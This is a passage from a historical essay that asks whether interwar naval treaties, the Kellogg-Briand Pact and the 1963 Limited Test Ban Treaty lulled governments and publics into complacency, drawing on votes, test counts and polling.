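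The Depression only partly explains why the United States built so few warships. The country also built little in the 1920s, when it was prosperous. The Depression did squeeze naval budgets after 1929, but it also helped restart construction in 1933, when Roosevelt's administration put $238 million into warships to create jobs.

Henry Stimson, who led the American delegation to the 1930 London naval conference, wrote in his memoirs that Congress and the president, with public support, had prevented the building of ships, and that the treaty had not. Stimson was defending his own work. He is clearly right that the treaties did not forbid the ships that were never built, but this does not quite answer Kaufman, who thinks the treaties influenced what Congress and the public wanted.

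Kaufman has a harder time explaining what happened after December 1934, when Japan gave the required two years' notice that it was leaving the treaties. Nobody could still think they would restrain Japan for long. Yet Arms Control Wonk notes that American plans in 1936 did not aim to reach even treaty strength until 1942. If faith in the treaties had been the main thing holding back construction, their visible collapse should have produced more urgency. Thrift and isolationism predated the treaties and persisted as they failed.

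Costlow's own account has a similar difficulty. He says arms control usually ratifies decisions states have already made, and that the 1922 limits matched what the governments could afford. He also says the treaty system helped weaken deterrence by discouraging rearmament. Both can be true, but the more the treaty merely recorded existing plans, the less it can have contributed to the later weakness.

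Supporters of a larger navy even found the limits useful, because "treaty strength" gave them an official target, and they wrote the 1934 act around it. Henrik Shipstead of Minnesota, who had opposed the treaty and also opposed the ships, told the Senate that anyone who had voted for the London treaty should, to be consistent, vote for the ships it permitted. The limits therefore encouraged some shipbuilding, but the effect was modest and came twelve years after the Washington treaty. The treaties probably delayed some American ships by making Congress wait for the next conference, but Congress would probably have built a weak fleet even without them.

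### The pact and the cruiser bill

In 1927 the French foreign minister, Aristide Briand, proposed that France and the United States renounce war with each other. Frank Kellogg, who had succeeded Hughes as secretary of state, preferred an agreement open to all countries. Fifteen governments signed the pact in Paris on 27 August 1928, and 31 more had joined by the time it took effect on 24 July 1929.

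The text, printed in the U.S. government's *Treaty between the United States and other Powers* (1928), has three short articles. In the first, the parties condemn the use of war to resolve international disputes and renounce it "as an instrument of national policy". In the second, they agree to settle all disputes only by peaceful means. The third covers ratification and new members. The treaty has no inspectors, court or sanctions. The nearest thing to a penalty is a statement in the preamble that a signatory resorting to war "should be denied the benefits furnished by this Treaty". Several governments also made clear that they kept the right of self-defence.

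The pact therefore falls between a declaratory commitment and a binding rule. It had legal force and named the states it bound, but set no definite consequence for a breach.

The Senate approved the pact on 15 January 1929 by 85 votes to one, according to Voteview, a database of congressional votes (*70th Congress > Senate > Vote 143*). The Dominion (1929), a New Zealand newspaper, identified the lone opponent as Senator Blaine. Fanning writes that the Senate attached amendments, but Kellogg said at the time that it had consented "without reservation, amendment or condition". Senators had instead obtained a committee report stating that the pact did not affect self-defence or the Monroe Doctrine, the American policy of keeping European powers out of the western hemisphere. On the day of the vote, President Calvin Coolidge told reporters that the treaty would "greatly increase the probability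 of permanent peace" (Coolidge, 1929, *Excerpts of the President's News Conference*).

The same Senate then turned to a bill for fifteen heavy cruisers and an aircraft carrier. Critics like to point this out, but the bill was older than the pact. The navy had originally asked for 71 ships at a cost of $725 million. Peace groups flooded Congress with letters and telegrams, and after eight weeks the chairman of the House Naval Affairs Committee replaced the proposal with one for sixteen ships. The House passed it in 1928. In May, Evening Post's *American Navy* (1928) reported that the Senate had defeated the bill by 44 votes to 22, but this was probably a vote on whether to take it up, because the bill was still pending in December.

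By then senators disagreed over whether to take up the pact or the cruiser bill first. The Press Association's *The Kellogg Pact*, a dispatch of 19 December, describes how two supporters of the pact blocked an attempt to bring up the cruiser bill. One of them, Senator King, tried to get the Senate to consider the pact instead. Senators resumed the cruiser debate the day after they approved the pact. They refused to cut the number of cruisers to nine and passed the bill by 68 votes to 12. Voteview dates the vote to 4 February, but the Australian and N.Z. Press Association's *The Naval Race*, a dispatch sent from Washington on 5 February, says it took place that day, exactly three weeks after the vote on the pact. Coolidge signed the bill on 13 February.

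The Senate had 96 seats, and 85 of its members had voted for the pact, so at least 57 of the 68 senators who voted for the cruisers must also have voted to renounce war. It is hard to argue that the pact had made them complacent about defense. Kellogg, too, still saw a need for naval strength. After Britain and France privately agreed in the summer of 1928 on a plan for limiting cruisers that the Americans thought unfair, he concluded that the "best answer" was to pass the naval bill as soon as possible.

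None of this shows that the pact stimulated spending. Many members of Congress supported the cruisers because a naval conference at Geneva had failed in 1927 and because they resented the Anglo-French plan. The authorised ships were also slow to appear. The Australian and N.Z. Press Association reported that the day after signing the bill, Coolidge asked for only about half the money that congressional leaders wanted for the first ships. In March 1934 Congress was still providing money to begin four of the cruisers it had authorised in 1929. Coolidge had been trying to hold down spending for years before the pact, so the delay is not clear evidence that the pact had a lulling effect.

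The pact does not seem to have lulled the peace movement's leaders, although disarmers later said the test ban had that effect on the movement. Carrie Chapman Catt, a former suffrage leader who headed a coalition of women's peace groups, supported the pact but called it "a poor dike with which to hold back the flood". Peace groups kept fighting the cruiser bill even when it looked certain to pass.

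The pact did hurt the peace groups, however. Fanning finds that church groups had spent so much time campaigning for ratification that they did not have enough left to organise against the cruisers. The pact had used up some of the movement's political capital without giving it any false assurance. This was only one reason for the defeat, since the peace groups were also quarrelling over tactics and the failure at Geneva had changed votes in Congress. The biggest reduction in the navy's plans, from 71 ships to sixteen, came before any government had signed the pact.

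### Whether the pact changed the law of conquest

Japan seized Manchuria in 1931, Italy invaded Ethiopia in 1935 and Germany invaded Poland in 1939. All three aggressors had signed the pact, and for decades most historians treated it as a joke. Oona Hathaway and Scott Shapiro, law professors at Yale, challenged this view in their 2017 book *The Internationalists*.

Before 1928 a state could lawfully go to war to enforce a claim and keep the land it won. Neutral countries had to treat both sides alike, so they could not lawfully impose sanctions on the aggressor alone. Hathaway and Shapiro argue that the Kellogg-Briand Pact undid all of these rules by outlawing war, since a state could no longer gain legal title by committing an illegal act. In January 1932 Stimson, by then secretary of state, announced that the United States would not recognise territorial changes made in violation of the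 pact. After the Second World War, Allied prosecutors at Nuremberg relied on the pact when they charged German leaders with waging aggressive war.

By their figures, an average state had a 1.33 percent chance of losing territory to conquest in any given year from 1816 to 1928, or about one loss every 75 years. After 1948 the chance fell to 0.17 percent, or about one loss every 590 years.

Many other things changed in the same period. Stephen Walt, a scholar of international relations at Harvard, argued in *Foreign Policy* that the book had not shown the pact to be responsible. Conquest fell after 1945, not after 1928, and by then there were nuclear weapons, American alliances and a United Nations Charter with its own ban on the use of force. Claims about lulling have the same problem, because they also lack a comparison with what would have happened without an agreement.

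Hathaway and Shapiro's partial answer is that after the war the victors reversed most of the conquests made after 1928 but generally let older ones stand, which suggests that the date of the pact mattered. The Soviet Union was an exception and kept much of what it had taken from its neighbours, but the United States refused for half a century to recognise its annexation of the Baltic states.

In a 2020 article in *International Organization*, the political scientist Dan Altman found that attempts to conquer whole countries had become rare since 1945, but that attempts to seize parts of them had remained far more common than earlier studies suggested. Governments now more often grab a small area and try to avoid a war over it. If the ban on conquest caused this change, it shifted some aggression toward these smaller seizures, which is still a considerable improvement for countries that might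 otherwise have disappeared.

Even on Hathaway and Shapiro's account, the pact did not achieve this alone. It gave Stimson grounds for refusing to recognise Japan's conquest of Manchuria, but his refusal did not make the Japanese army leave. Japan lost Manchuria in 1945, after a war that the United States fought with a fleet far larger than the one the Senate had authorised in 1929.

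## The 1963 test ban and the move to underground testing

The Kellogg–Briand Pact was easy to sign because it had no means of checking compliance. A ban on nuclear tests was harder to agree on. From October 1958, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union tried for nearly five years to agree on how to police a ban on all tests. They failed and settled for a treaty covering only the tests they could detect from outside each other's borders.

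### Seven inspections or three

Distant instruments can pick up traces of a nuclear explosion in the air or under water, but an explosion deep underground mostly leaves a tremor, which a faraway seismometer may not be able to tell from a small earthquake. In the summer of 1958, scientists from both blocs met in Geneva to study the problem. According to the National Academies' *Nuclear Test Bans*, they concluded that 160 to 170 manned stations on land and ten ships, backed by on-site inspections, could identify explosions as small as one to five kilotons. The Hiroshima bomb was 15 kilotons, equal in energy to 15,000 tons of TNT.

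This consensus lasted only a few months. After a new series of underground tests, American officials announced that the smallest explosion they could distinguish from an earthquake was about twice as large as the Geneva scientists had estimated. They added that a country could cheat by setting off a bomb in a huge cavity, which would weaken the tremor a hundredfold or more. The Soviet delegation called these claims an attempt to prevent agreement.

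The Soviets were right to object, at least about the earthquakes. Burr and Montford explain in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (2003) that the US Air Force office behind the new figures had greatly overestimated the number of small earthquakes in the Soviet Union. More earthquakes would mean more suspicious tremors, and so more inspections. The work was so secret that no one found the mistake for several years.

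Khrushchev regarded the inspectors as spies. The JFK Library notes that the Soviet Union had also vastly exaggerated how many nuclear weapons it could deliver, and Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position".

The two sides ended up haggling over how many inspections to allow each year. The Americans had wanted about 20 and came down to seven, while Khrushchev offered two or three. Some participants thought five was the obvious compromise, and Kennedy was privately willing to consider it, but neither leader felt secure enough at home to propose it. Khrushchev told Western visitors that he had used up his political credit with his colleagues to get them to accept three. Kennedy faced opposition from the military, the weapons laboratories and influential members of Congress.

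Each side was two inspections away from a compromise on numbers, but the negotiators also disagreed about how inspectors would work and how many automatic seismic stations each country would host. The Americans wanted eight to ten on Soviet soil, and the Soviets offered three. The National Academies find it difficult to judge whether the two sides could have settled these details even if their leaders had agreed on the number of inspections. A complete ban would also have needed the approval of two-thirds of the Senate, and in June 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff had declared that a ban without adequate on-site checks, or without an exemption for tests too small to detect, was incompatible with national security.

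### A treaty without inspectors

In 1959, 1961 and 1962, Britain and the United States proposed a test ban that left out underground tests. Moscow refused each time, insisting on a complete ban. On 2 July 1963 Khrushchev withdrew his offer of three inspections and said he would now accept a ban limited to tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water.

The American envoy, Averell Harriman, had instructions to seek a complete ban first, but gave up on it almost at once. According to Kimball and Boese's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 40*, Khrushchev ruled out even one inspection at their first meeting on 15 July. He compared American promises not to spy to a cat's promise to eat the mice in a room and leave the bacon. The Americans also telephoned Soviet geophysicists they knew, who would have been needed for any serious talks about underground tests, but nobody answered.

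Because the treaty did not cover underground tests, the negotiators had no inspection quota to argue about and no control system to design. Each country would monitor the others with its own equipment. The negotiators finished on 25 July, ten days after they began, or 12 by the JFK Library's count. Their few remaining disputes were minor. The Americans wanted to allow peaceful explosions in the atmosphere if all parties consented, but dropped the idea in return for clauses on amendment and withdrawal.

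The treaty has no time limit. Its first article prohibits any nuclear explosion in the atmosphere, in outer space or under water, and any underground explosion that spreads radioactive debris beyond the borders of the country responsible. A party may leave on three months' notice if "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests. The treaty sets no penalty for a violation, but the other parties could withdraw and resume testing, which was a real loss for a government that had signed to stop their tests. In the preamble, the parties say they seek an end to all test explosions "for all time".

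The complete test ban was already stalled when Khrushchev accepted the limited one in July 1963, so it is hard to argue that the limited ban was a substitute for it at that point, as critics often suggest. The criticism is more plausible over a longer period. The National Academies conclude that ending open-air tests reduced the pressure for a complete ban, partly by calming the public, and that governments made little serious effort to negotiate one for the next 14 years.

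### The price of the Joint Chiefs' support

The Joint Chiefs disliked even the smaller treaty. Their top-secret assessment for McNamara, now available as the State Department's *Unsigned Memorandum to McNamara, July 16* (1963), warned that the United States would be unable to test bombs of 10 to 100 megatons, whether its missile silos would survive an attack, or whether its warheads could get through Soviet defences. The Soviets probably knew more about some of these matters already, and might learn more by cheating. The Chiefs called the treaty "militarily disadvantageous" and thought only overriding non-military considerations could justify it. They objected to it less than to a complete ban, since underground tests would keep the laboratories busy and their scientists employed.

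If the Chiefs had testified against the treaty, Burr and Montford argue, they would have doomed it. The administration won them over by agreeing to four safeguards:

- a comprehensive and continuing programme of underground tests;
- support to keep the weapons laboratories strong;
- the means to resume atmospheric testing promptly;
- better equipment for detecting violations.

Kennedy put these promises in writing on 10 September in his *Letter to Senate Leaders Restating the Administration's Views* (Kennedy, 1963), which gave eight "unqualified and unequivocal assurances". The first was that underground testing would be "vigorously and diligently carried forward" until changes in other countries' policies made a fuller treaty possible. Others had little to do with testing, such as the assurances that the treaty did not restrict the use of nuclear weapons in war and did not imply recognition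 of East Germany.

The Federation of American Scientists' *FAS Test-Ban Statement*, published that September, linked the letter to senators' worries about "euphoria". Krepon also describes the safeguards as protection against euphoria. But in their July memorandum, the Chiefs had already asked for continued progress through underground testing and readiness to resume testing in the atmosphere, without mentioning public mood. They wanted these programmes for military reasons and would probably have demanded them even if nobody had expected the public to relax. The safeguards may still have prevented some lulling, but they are weak evidence that fear of lulling produced them.

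### The hearings and the vote

By the time Maxwell Taylor testified, concern about euphoria had become central to the Chiefs' case. He told the Senate that their most serious reservations were about euphoria, which might affect allies as well as Americans. The argument suited officers who had decided to support the treaty, because it let them express unease without calling its terms unacceptable. It also gave senators a reason to hold Kennedy to the safeguards.

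The treaty's opponents raised several objections. Lewis Strauss, who had played down the danger of fallout as head of the Atomic Energy Commission, argued that people who hate war are "attracted by any apparently reasonable proposal that is labeled 'peace'". This is almost entirely an argument about lulling, and it would apply to almost any arms treaty. Robert Strausz-Hupé was troubled by a "psychological atmosphere", meaning a belief that the two sides were moving step by step into a period of détente. Kennedy had presented such a reduction in tension as the treaty's first benefit, so he and Strausz-Hupé disagreed less about how the treaty would affect opinion than about whether the new opinion would be mistaken.

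Edward Teller, the former director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, wanted weapons testing to continue and had argued for years that the Soviets could hide underground explosions. The 1963 treaty avoided this objection to a complete ban by leaving underground tests legal.

Senator John Stennis of Mississippi, whose subcommittee had held closed hearings on testing for a year, told the Senate on 6 September that the treaty's military disadvantages were "serious and formidable" and that he would vote no. His statement appears in the CIA's *Interim Report on Military and Technical Implications of the Partial Test Ban* (1963), a set of pages from the Congressional Record that also contains some of the best direct evidence of false assurance in 1963. Another senator, who reluctantly intended to vote for the treaty, said that despite the president's solemn warnings, his mail and that of most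 members showed people expecting the threat of nuclear war to vanish and world disarmament to follow soon. He was describing the letters from memory, and people who write to senators are not a cross-section of the public, but as a reluctant supporter he had little reason to invent them.

The Senate approved the treaty on 24 September by 80 votes to 19. Approval required 66 of the 99 votes cast, so the treaty would have failed if 15 supporters had voted against it. It entered into force on 10 October.

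### What Kennedy told the public

President Kennedy had tried to keep expectations down. In his televised *Address to the Nation on the Limited Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* on 26 July, the day after the talks ended, Kennedy (1963) said that the treaty would not end the threat of nuclear war, reduce stockpiles, halt the production of nuclear weapons, restrict their use, or remove the need for arms or allies. "This treaty is not the millennium," he said. He warned that nothing could damage the Western cause more than a belief "that peace has already been achieved".

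This was far more careful than Hughes's claims for the Washington treaty. But Kennedy also called the agreement "a shaft of light" and a victory for mankind, and he needed public enthusiasm to win over the Senate. He claimed four benefits: less tension and a path to further agreements, less fallout, fewer new nuclear states, and a limit on the arms race that would make the country safer. Listeners who remembered these hopes could easily forget the list of things the treaty would not change.

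Kennedy's address included the kind of warning that restored support for a carbon tax in experiments by Hagmann and colleagues, but the senators' mail suggests that many people were euphoric anyway. They might have been more euphoric without the warning. A sentence that works in a five-minute survey may also have much less effect amid two months of headlines and celebrations.

### Counting the tests

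Kennedy predicted that the treaty would "radically reduce" the testing that both sides would otherwise conduct. Boyer counters that the United States conducted more tests in the five years after 1963 than in the five years before. The yearly figures below come from *Estimated number of nuclear explosions, 1945–2006*, which combines official lists with Swedish government estimates. The "open-air" columns include a few underwater tests.

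| Year | US open-air | US underground | Soviet open-air | Soviet underground |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1954 | 6 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 1955 | 17 | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| 1956 | 18 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| 1957 | 27 | 5 | 16 | 0 |
| 1958 | 62 | 15 | 34 | 0 |
| 1959 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1960 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1961 | 0 | 10 | 58 | 1 |
| 1962 | 39 | 57 | 78 | 1 |
| 1963 | 4 | 43 | 0 | 0 |
| 1964 | 0 | 45 | 0 | 9 |
| 1965 | 0 | 38 | 0 | 14 |
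| 1966 | 0 | 48 | 0 | 18 |
| 1967 | 0 | 42 | 0 | 17 |
| 1968 | 0 | 56 | 0 | 17 |

The American totals match the official list in the U.S. Department of Energy's *United States Nuclear Tests* (2015), except that the list classes the four open-air tests of 1963 as joint tests with Britain.

Boyer is right about the numbers. The United States conducted 183 tests from 1958 to 1962 and 229 from 1964 to 1968, an increase of a quarter. But a moratorium took up nearly three of the five earlier years. Eisenhower stopped American testing on 31 October 1958, and it resumed on 15 September 1961, two weeks after the Soviets broke the pause. In the remaining 25 months or so, the United States tested about 86 times a year, compared with 46 times a year after the treaty.

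That correction overshoots, because the active months were unusually busy. All three nuclear powers hurried to finish tests before the moratorium began, and in 1962 the two superpowers were answering each other's test series. Other baselines give other answers:

| Five years of testing | US tests | Soviet tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1954–58, before the moratorium | 151 | 75 |
| 1958–62, Boyer's comparison | 183 | 172 |
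| 1956–58 and 1961–62, skipping the two years without tests | 233 | 197 |
| 1964–68, after the treaty | 229 | 75 |

Depending on the baseline, American testing rose by half, rose by a quarter or hardly changed. It averaged 27 tests a year in 1953–62 and 39 in 1964–73. None of these comparisons supports Kennedy's prediction for the United States. Soviet testing, which Boyer's comparison leaves out, fell by more than half from its 1958–62 level and was no higher than in the mid-1950s. The Soviets had carried out only two underground tests before the treaty, and the Joint Chiefs had expected greater American experience to give the United States an initial advantage. A Soviet pause to learn the new method may explain part of the drop.

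The table also shows how much testing moved underground. From 1958–62 to 1964–68, the United States conducted 101 fewer open-air tests and 147 more underground ones, an offset share (underground tests added per open-air test given up) of about 1.5. The Soviet Union conducted 170 fewer open-air tests and 73 more underground ones, an offset share of about 0.4. The combined share was about 0.8, so by this crude count the increase in underground testing offset most of the reduction in open-air testing.

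The treaty was not the only cause of the move underground, because the United States had begun it earlier. In 1962, the year before the treaty, the Americans carried out 57 underground tests, more than in any of the next six years. Kimball and Boese write that the treaty drove testing underground. That is a fair description of Soviet testing, but more than half of American tests were already underground. Krepon's statement that the safeguards resulted in more than 700 underground tests also overstates their effect. The Department of Energy lists 705 tests from 1964 to 1992, including 22 joint tests with Britain, but many of them would surely have taken place without any promise to the Joint Chiefs.

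### Clean air and better warheads

The reduction in fallout was large and lasting. Governments carried out 461 open-air and underwater tests up to the end of 1963 and 69 afterwards, all by France and China, which had refused to sign. France stopped these tests in 1974 and China in 1980. Underground tests sometimes leaked radioactive gas, as the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally* points out, but they released far less into the air that people in other countries breathed.

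The health benefit is harder to measure. A US government study completed in 2001 tentatively linked fallout from 1950s tests to more than 11,000 cancer deaths in the United States alone. This gives some idea of the harm that further open-air testing could have done, though nobody knows how many more tests there would have been.

Neither superpower was testing much in the atmosphere when the treaty was signed. The tally shows no Soviet tests in 1963, and Kennedy had promised in June to refrain from atmospheric tests as long as others did. The treaty arguably formalised an existing pause, but this pause lasted longer than the earlier moratorium, which had also rested on public promises. The moratorium collapsed in 1961, when the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing and did so the next day. It conducted 30 atmospheric tests in 60 days, including one of 57 megatons. After 1963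 none of the three signatories tested in the atmosphere again. The legal obligation probably helped, and so did the freedom to test underground, which made the treaty much easier to keep than the moratorium had been.

Kennedy also hoped to slow the spread of nuclear weapons. In March 1963 he had feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s. A new nuclear state that respected the treaty would have to test underground, which cost more. Some of his advisers doubted that this would stop anyone but thought it worth a try. China exploded its first bomb in the atmosphere a year after the treaty took effect. India tested underground in 1974, and by the end of the decade only six countries had tested. Kennedy's forecast was much too gloomy, but the test ban was one of several obstacles to new nuclear states, and its contribution may have been small.

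Warhead development continued with few interruptions. Stone wrote in The New York Review of Books that scientists had learned to do underground almost everything they once thought possible only in the atmosphere. His examples were missile defences, the decoys and other devices for defeating them, and missiles carrying several warheads aimed at separate targets. He called the treaty "a bonanza for the military". But in July 1963 the Joint Chiefs had warned that the treaty would block important tests of missile defences and of ways to penetrate them. If Stone was right, the Chiefs had overestimated what the country was giving up. The treaty did end explosions on the scale of the Soviet 57-megaton test. The larger American underground tests that Boyer mentions were about fifty times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, or roughly 750 kilotons.

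Kennedy told the Senate that Soviet and American tests since 1959 had not substantially altered the strategic balance. He meant to reassure hawks that the United States would lose little by giving up open-air tests. His claim also implies that stopping them had little military benefit, and disarmers later made a similar complaint.

*Two faces of the Limited Test Ban Treaty* (Hamblin, 2013) observes that people still disagree about what there is to celebrate. Bernard Feld judged the treaty an ecological blessing but an arms-control disaster, which is half right. The ecological benefit is well documented, but "disaster" suggests that the treaty made the arms race worse, and the test counts do not show this. American testing continued at about the pace one might have expected, and Soviet testing fell. The treaty was a poor result compared with a complete ban, but the realistic alternative in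 1963 was probably more testing in every environment, including the air.

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty on 3 July 1974. It limited underground weapons tests to 150 kilotons, ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The treaty entered into force in December 1990, after the last Soviet test that October. The last American test was in September 1992.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans nuclear explosions everywhere, opened for signature on 24 September 1996. The US Senate rejected it in 1999 by 51 votes to 48. As of October 2025, according to the Arms Control Association, it had not entered into force because nine of the states that must ratify it had not done so. The United States and China have signed but not ratified it, Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have never signed.

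## The anti-nuclear movement after the test ban

Governments made little effort to ban underground tests in the decade after 1963, and few people pressed them to. Yet a few years earlier, protests against nuclear testing had drawn huge crowds in Europe, Japan and North America. Disarmament advocates such as I. F. Stone blamed the test ban treaty for the decline in protest.

### What the protesters wanted

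The movement grew out of fear of hydrogen bomb tests, which from 1954 spread fallout around the world. In November 1957 Norman Cousins, the editor of the Saturday Review, helped launch the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy, or SANE, with a newspaper advertisement that urged all countries to stop testing immediately. Cousins wrote that stopping the tests would provide "a place to begin on the larger question of armaments control", as the historian Wittner notes in *Norman Cousins and the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963*. SANE relied on advertisements, famous supporters and friendly politicians. It had some 25,000 members, according to Wittner's *Nuclear Protest Movements*.

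Other American groups preferred public protest. The Student Peace Union began in Chicago in 1959 and attracted hundreds of delegates to its conventions. Women Strike for Peace started in the Washington area in 1961 and, Boyer says, quickly organised demonstrations by 50,000 women in sixty cities. In February 1962 a coalition of campus groups brought 5,000 students to the capital. Some of them met officials at the White House, and one proudly reported that a secretary had praised their grooming.

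Britain's Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament (CND) asked for more than SANE did. "Ban the Bomb" was only a slogan for a new foreign policy, according to an article from the years of CND's marches, republished by the New Statesman (2026). The marchers wanted all countries to disarm, but thought Britain should do so "if necessary, alone". CND had 459 local groups by 1960, and that year the opposition Labour Party's conference voted for unilateral nuclear disarmament, according to Shaw (2025) in *Ban the bomb, 1952–63*. The organisers expected about 300 people for the first march to the weapons research centre at Aldermaston, in 1958, but CND says that around 8,000 gathered there on the final day. Later marches drew as many as 150,000, according to Wittner (2013) in *How Disarmament Activists Saved the World from Nuclear War*.

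The 1963 treaty gave SANE part of what it had called a starting point. CND got very little of what it wanted, since Britain kept its bombs and could still test them underground. Anyone who had joined either group for its larger aims had good reason to keep campaigning.

### How quickly the movement faded

Only 25 delegates came to the Student Peace Union's convention in the spring of 1964, and the organisation disbanded. Boyer finds that the number of American magazine articles about nuclear weapons dropped steeply after 1963, although he gives no counts. Writers also produced far fewer science-fiction stories about nuclear war. In January 1964 Eugene Rabinowitch, the editor of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, was already complaining that the public's "acute concern and frantic search for solutions did not last long". He blamed the end of the Cuban crisis, the test ban and vague signs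 of better relations with Moscow.

In the opinion polls Boyer cites, the share of Americans who named war, especially nuclear war, as the nation's most urgent problem fell from 64 percent in 1959 to 16 percent in 1965. This drop probably overstates the treaty's effect. Boyer's footnote cites two different publications for the figures, so the pollsters may not have asked the same question. Much of the drop may also have come before the treaty. Smith (2003) reports in *The Cuban Missile Crisis and U.S. Public Opinion* that in January 1963, seven months before the treaty, the National Opinion Research Center asked Americans to choose the most important issue from a list of eight. Only 24 percent chose the danger of world war, fewer than chose communism inside the United States. People may answer differently when choosing from a list than when they can name anything, but the 24 percent share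 suggests a smaller drop after the treaty than Boyer's figures do.

Membership figures would be better evidence, but no good series exists for these years. The figure of 25,000 members for SANE is from its peak. CND did not officially register members until 1967, according to a student poster by Plonka at the University of Warwick.

### Trouble before August 1963

Some of the decline started before the treaty. In 1960 Senator Thomas Dodd of Connecticut claimed that communists had infiltrated SANE. Its board responded by barring communists and revoking the charter of its New York committee. Several directors resigned, including the chemist Linus Pauling, and SANE's student branch broke away. Membership "declined drastically", according to an EBSCO article. Another EBSCO article says the treaty "accelerated" the loss of members, which is a weaker claim than saying it caused the loss.

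But SANE was only one part of the movement. Boyer points out that many people who were fed up with SANE joined livelier groups, and that marches and petitions increased from 1960 to 1962. The sudden drop in American activism did come after the treaty.

In Britain the decline started sooner but was slower. A socialist pamphlet from the early 1980s, *CND 1958–65: lessons of the first wave*, says the urgency of 1961 had gone within a few years. CND never effectively resumed its fight inside the Labour Party, and its civil disobedience shrank. The Aldermaston marches kept their size for another two years, but by 1965 CND was "a shell of its former self". The pamphlet draws lessons for a new campaign and may overstate the old one's failures, though Plonka also dates CND's loss of popularity from 1962.

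Elsewhere the marches were still growing. About 200,000 people joined Easter marches in 13 countries in 1962, and half a million did in 20 countries in 1964. If the treaty had reassured protesters everywhere at once, the total should have fallen by then.

These differences suggest that local quarrels and politics mattered a good deal. They cannot show how much the treaty mattered, because it came into force for everyone at the same time, and a proper comparison would need a country where people had not heard about it.

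In the 1964 election, the British Conservatives tried to use the treaty against the movement. Their poster showed a lounging protester with a CND sign, above the words "meanwhile the Conservatives have signed the Test Ban Treaty". Shaw (2025), in *The campaign and the new movements, 1964–79*, says that this attempt to make defence an election issue had little success. Labour won after criticising the planned Polaris missile submarines in much the same terms as CND. But the new prime minister, Harold Wilson, kept Polaris and only cut the number of submarines from five to four. Shaw thinks that CND was by then too weak to stop officials from persuading him to keep it. This is one of the few cases where a stronger movement might have won something specific, although Wilson could have kept the submarines anyway.

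### Boyer's explanations, and Wittner's

Boyer considers several reasons why Americans lost interest and finds two popular theories inadequate. The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton thought that people deaden their feelings about nuclear weapons because the prospect of annihilation is unbearable. Others blamed the influence of the Pentagon and its contractors. Boyer objects that both explanations apply equally well to the 1950s, when people did protest, so he looks for causes that changed around 1963.

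The test ban treaty may have weakened the anti-nuclear movement by making the danger seem smaller. Samuel Day, a later editor of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, wrote in 1975 that the "elaborate staging" of arms control talks had "doubtless persuaded many that the threat is diminishing", though the word "doubtless" suggests that he was guessing. A 1963 manifesto by Students for a Democratic Society (SDS), the leading organisation of the student New Left, is better evidence. It cited the test ban as a sign that the Kennedy administration deeply wanted to avoid general nuclear war. SDS expected the same officials to pursue subversion and small wars abroad, and decided to concentrate on opposing those.

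These committed activists took a weak treaty as a reason to work on something else, much as the environmental activists studied by Malhotra and colleagues asked for less regulation after hearing about modest voluntary programmes. It is harder to say whether their assurance was false, because the officials did avoid nuclear war, but decades without one do not prove that the risk was low. Boyer calls the students' confidence "a remarkable gesture of faith", especially since they distrusted the government about nearly everything else.

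The treaty also made nuclear weapons less visible. Underground tests produced no mushroom clouds for television and put far less fallout in milk. The psychiatrist Jerome Frank wrote in 1967 that missiles "cannot be seen, felt, tasted, or smelled, and so we scarcely think of them". This change took effect immediately, and it could lead people to stop thinking about the danger even if they didn't believe the treaty had ended it. If the superpowers had moved their tests underground without signing anything, protest might have faded for the same reason.

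Boyer also thinks that enthusiasm for civilian nuclear power softened fears of nuclear war. Glenn Seaborg, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, promised cheap electricity, medical wonders and power stations in "park-like settings". In a 1967 speech called "Need We Fear Our Nuclear Future?", he answered no without mentioning weapons. But the power programme gained momentum only in the mid-1960s, and the Student Peace Union was gone by the spring of 1964. Enthusiasm for nuclear power can therefore hardly have caused the initial drop in fear, though it may have helped keep fear low.

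Deterrence theory also fits poorly with the timing of the movement's decline. By the 1960s a small group of civilian experts dominated nuclear strategy, and Boyer compares the public's grasp of their ideas to a medieval peasant's grasp of Thomas Aquinas. The ideas were also comforting, because they implied that neither side would start a war if each could destroy the other even after a surprise attack, and the missiles could stay in their silos forever. But McNamara gave the theory its greatest publicity in 1967, too late to explain what happened in 1964. The theory was already obscure in 1959, when the educator Robert Hutchins asked whether democracy could cope with such planning, yet the movement was growing fast that year.

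Vietnam was probably the main reason the movement did not recover. American involvement escalated sharply in February 1965, and the war was soon killing thousands of people, while nuclear war remained only a possibility. When SANE's board met in July 1966, disarmament, nuclear tests and the spread of nuclear weapons shared item 9 on an agenda otherwise full of Vietnam and related matters. The board decided that Vietnam must get "the major emphasis" until the war was over. In a 1969 Gallup poll, 63 percent of Americans mentioned Vietnam among the country's most important problems and only 2 percent mentioned nuclear war. That year SANE dropped "Nuclear" from its name.

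The Vietnam War had begun to attract activists even before the escalation. A student group formed at the University of Wisconsin in 1962 to oppose nuclear testing dropped the subject in the autumn of 1963 to organise a rally about the war. Other students went into civil rights work or tried to organise the poor. SDS members who tried to organise slum residents found that they cared more about garbage collection than about the arms race.

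Wittner agrees about Vietnam and adds that many activists were exhausted after a decade of campaigning. He also thinks the treaty and the easing of US–Soviet tension convinced many of them, like the general public, that the nuclear crisis was over. In an interview with Waging Nonviolence, he said many people "assumed their governments were solving the nuclear problem". Wittner knows the movement well, having written a three-volume history of it and served as a leader of SANE's successor, Peace Action, but he does not offer a way to separate the people who were reassured from those who were just tired.

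### Little sign of euphoria in the polls

If the treaty had caused widespread false assurance, Americans should have become less afraid of war and more hopeful about the Soviet Union soon after it was signed. Gallup asked about both, and Smith collected the results. The table shows selected polls.

| Poll | Expected a world war within five years | Thought a peaceful settlement with Russia was possible |
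|---|---|---|
| August 1959 | 19% | – |
| December 1959 | – | 66% |
| September 1961 | 53% | – |
| January 1962 | – | 53% |
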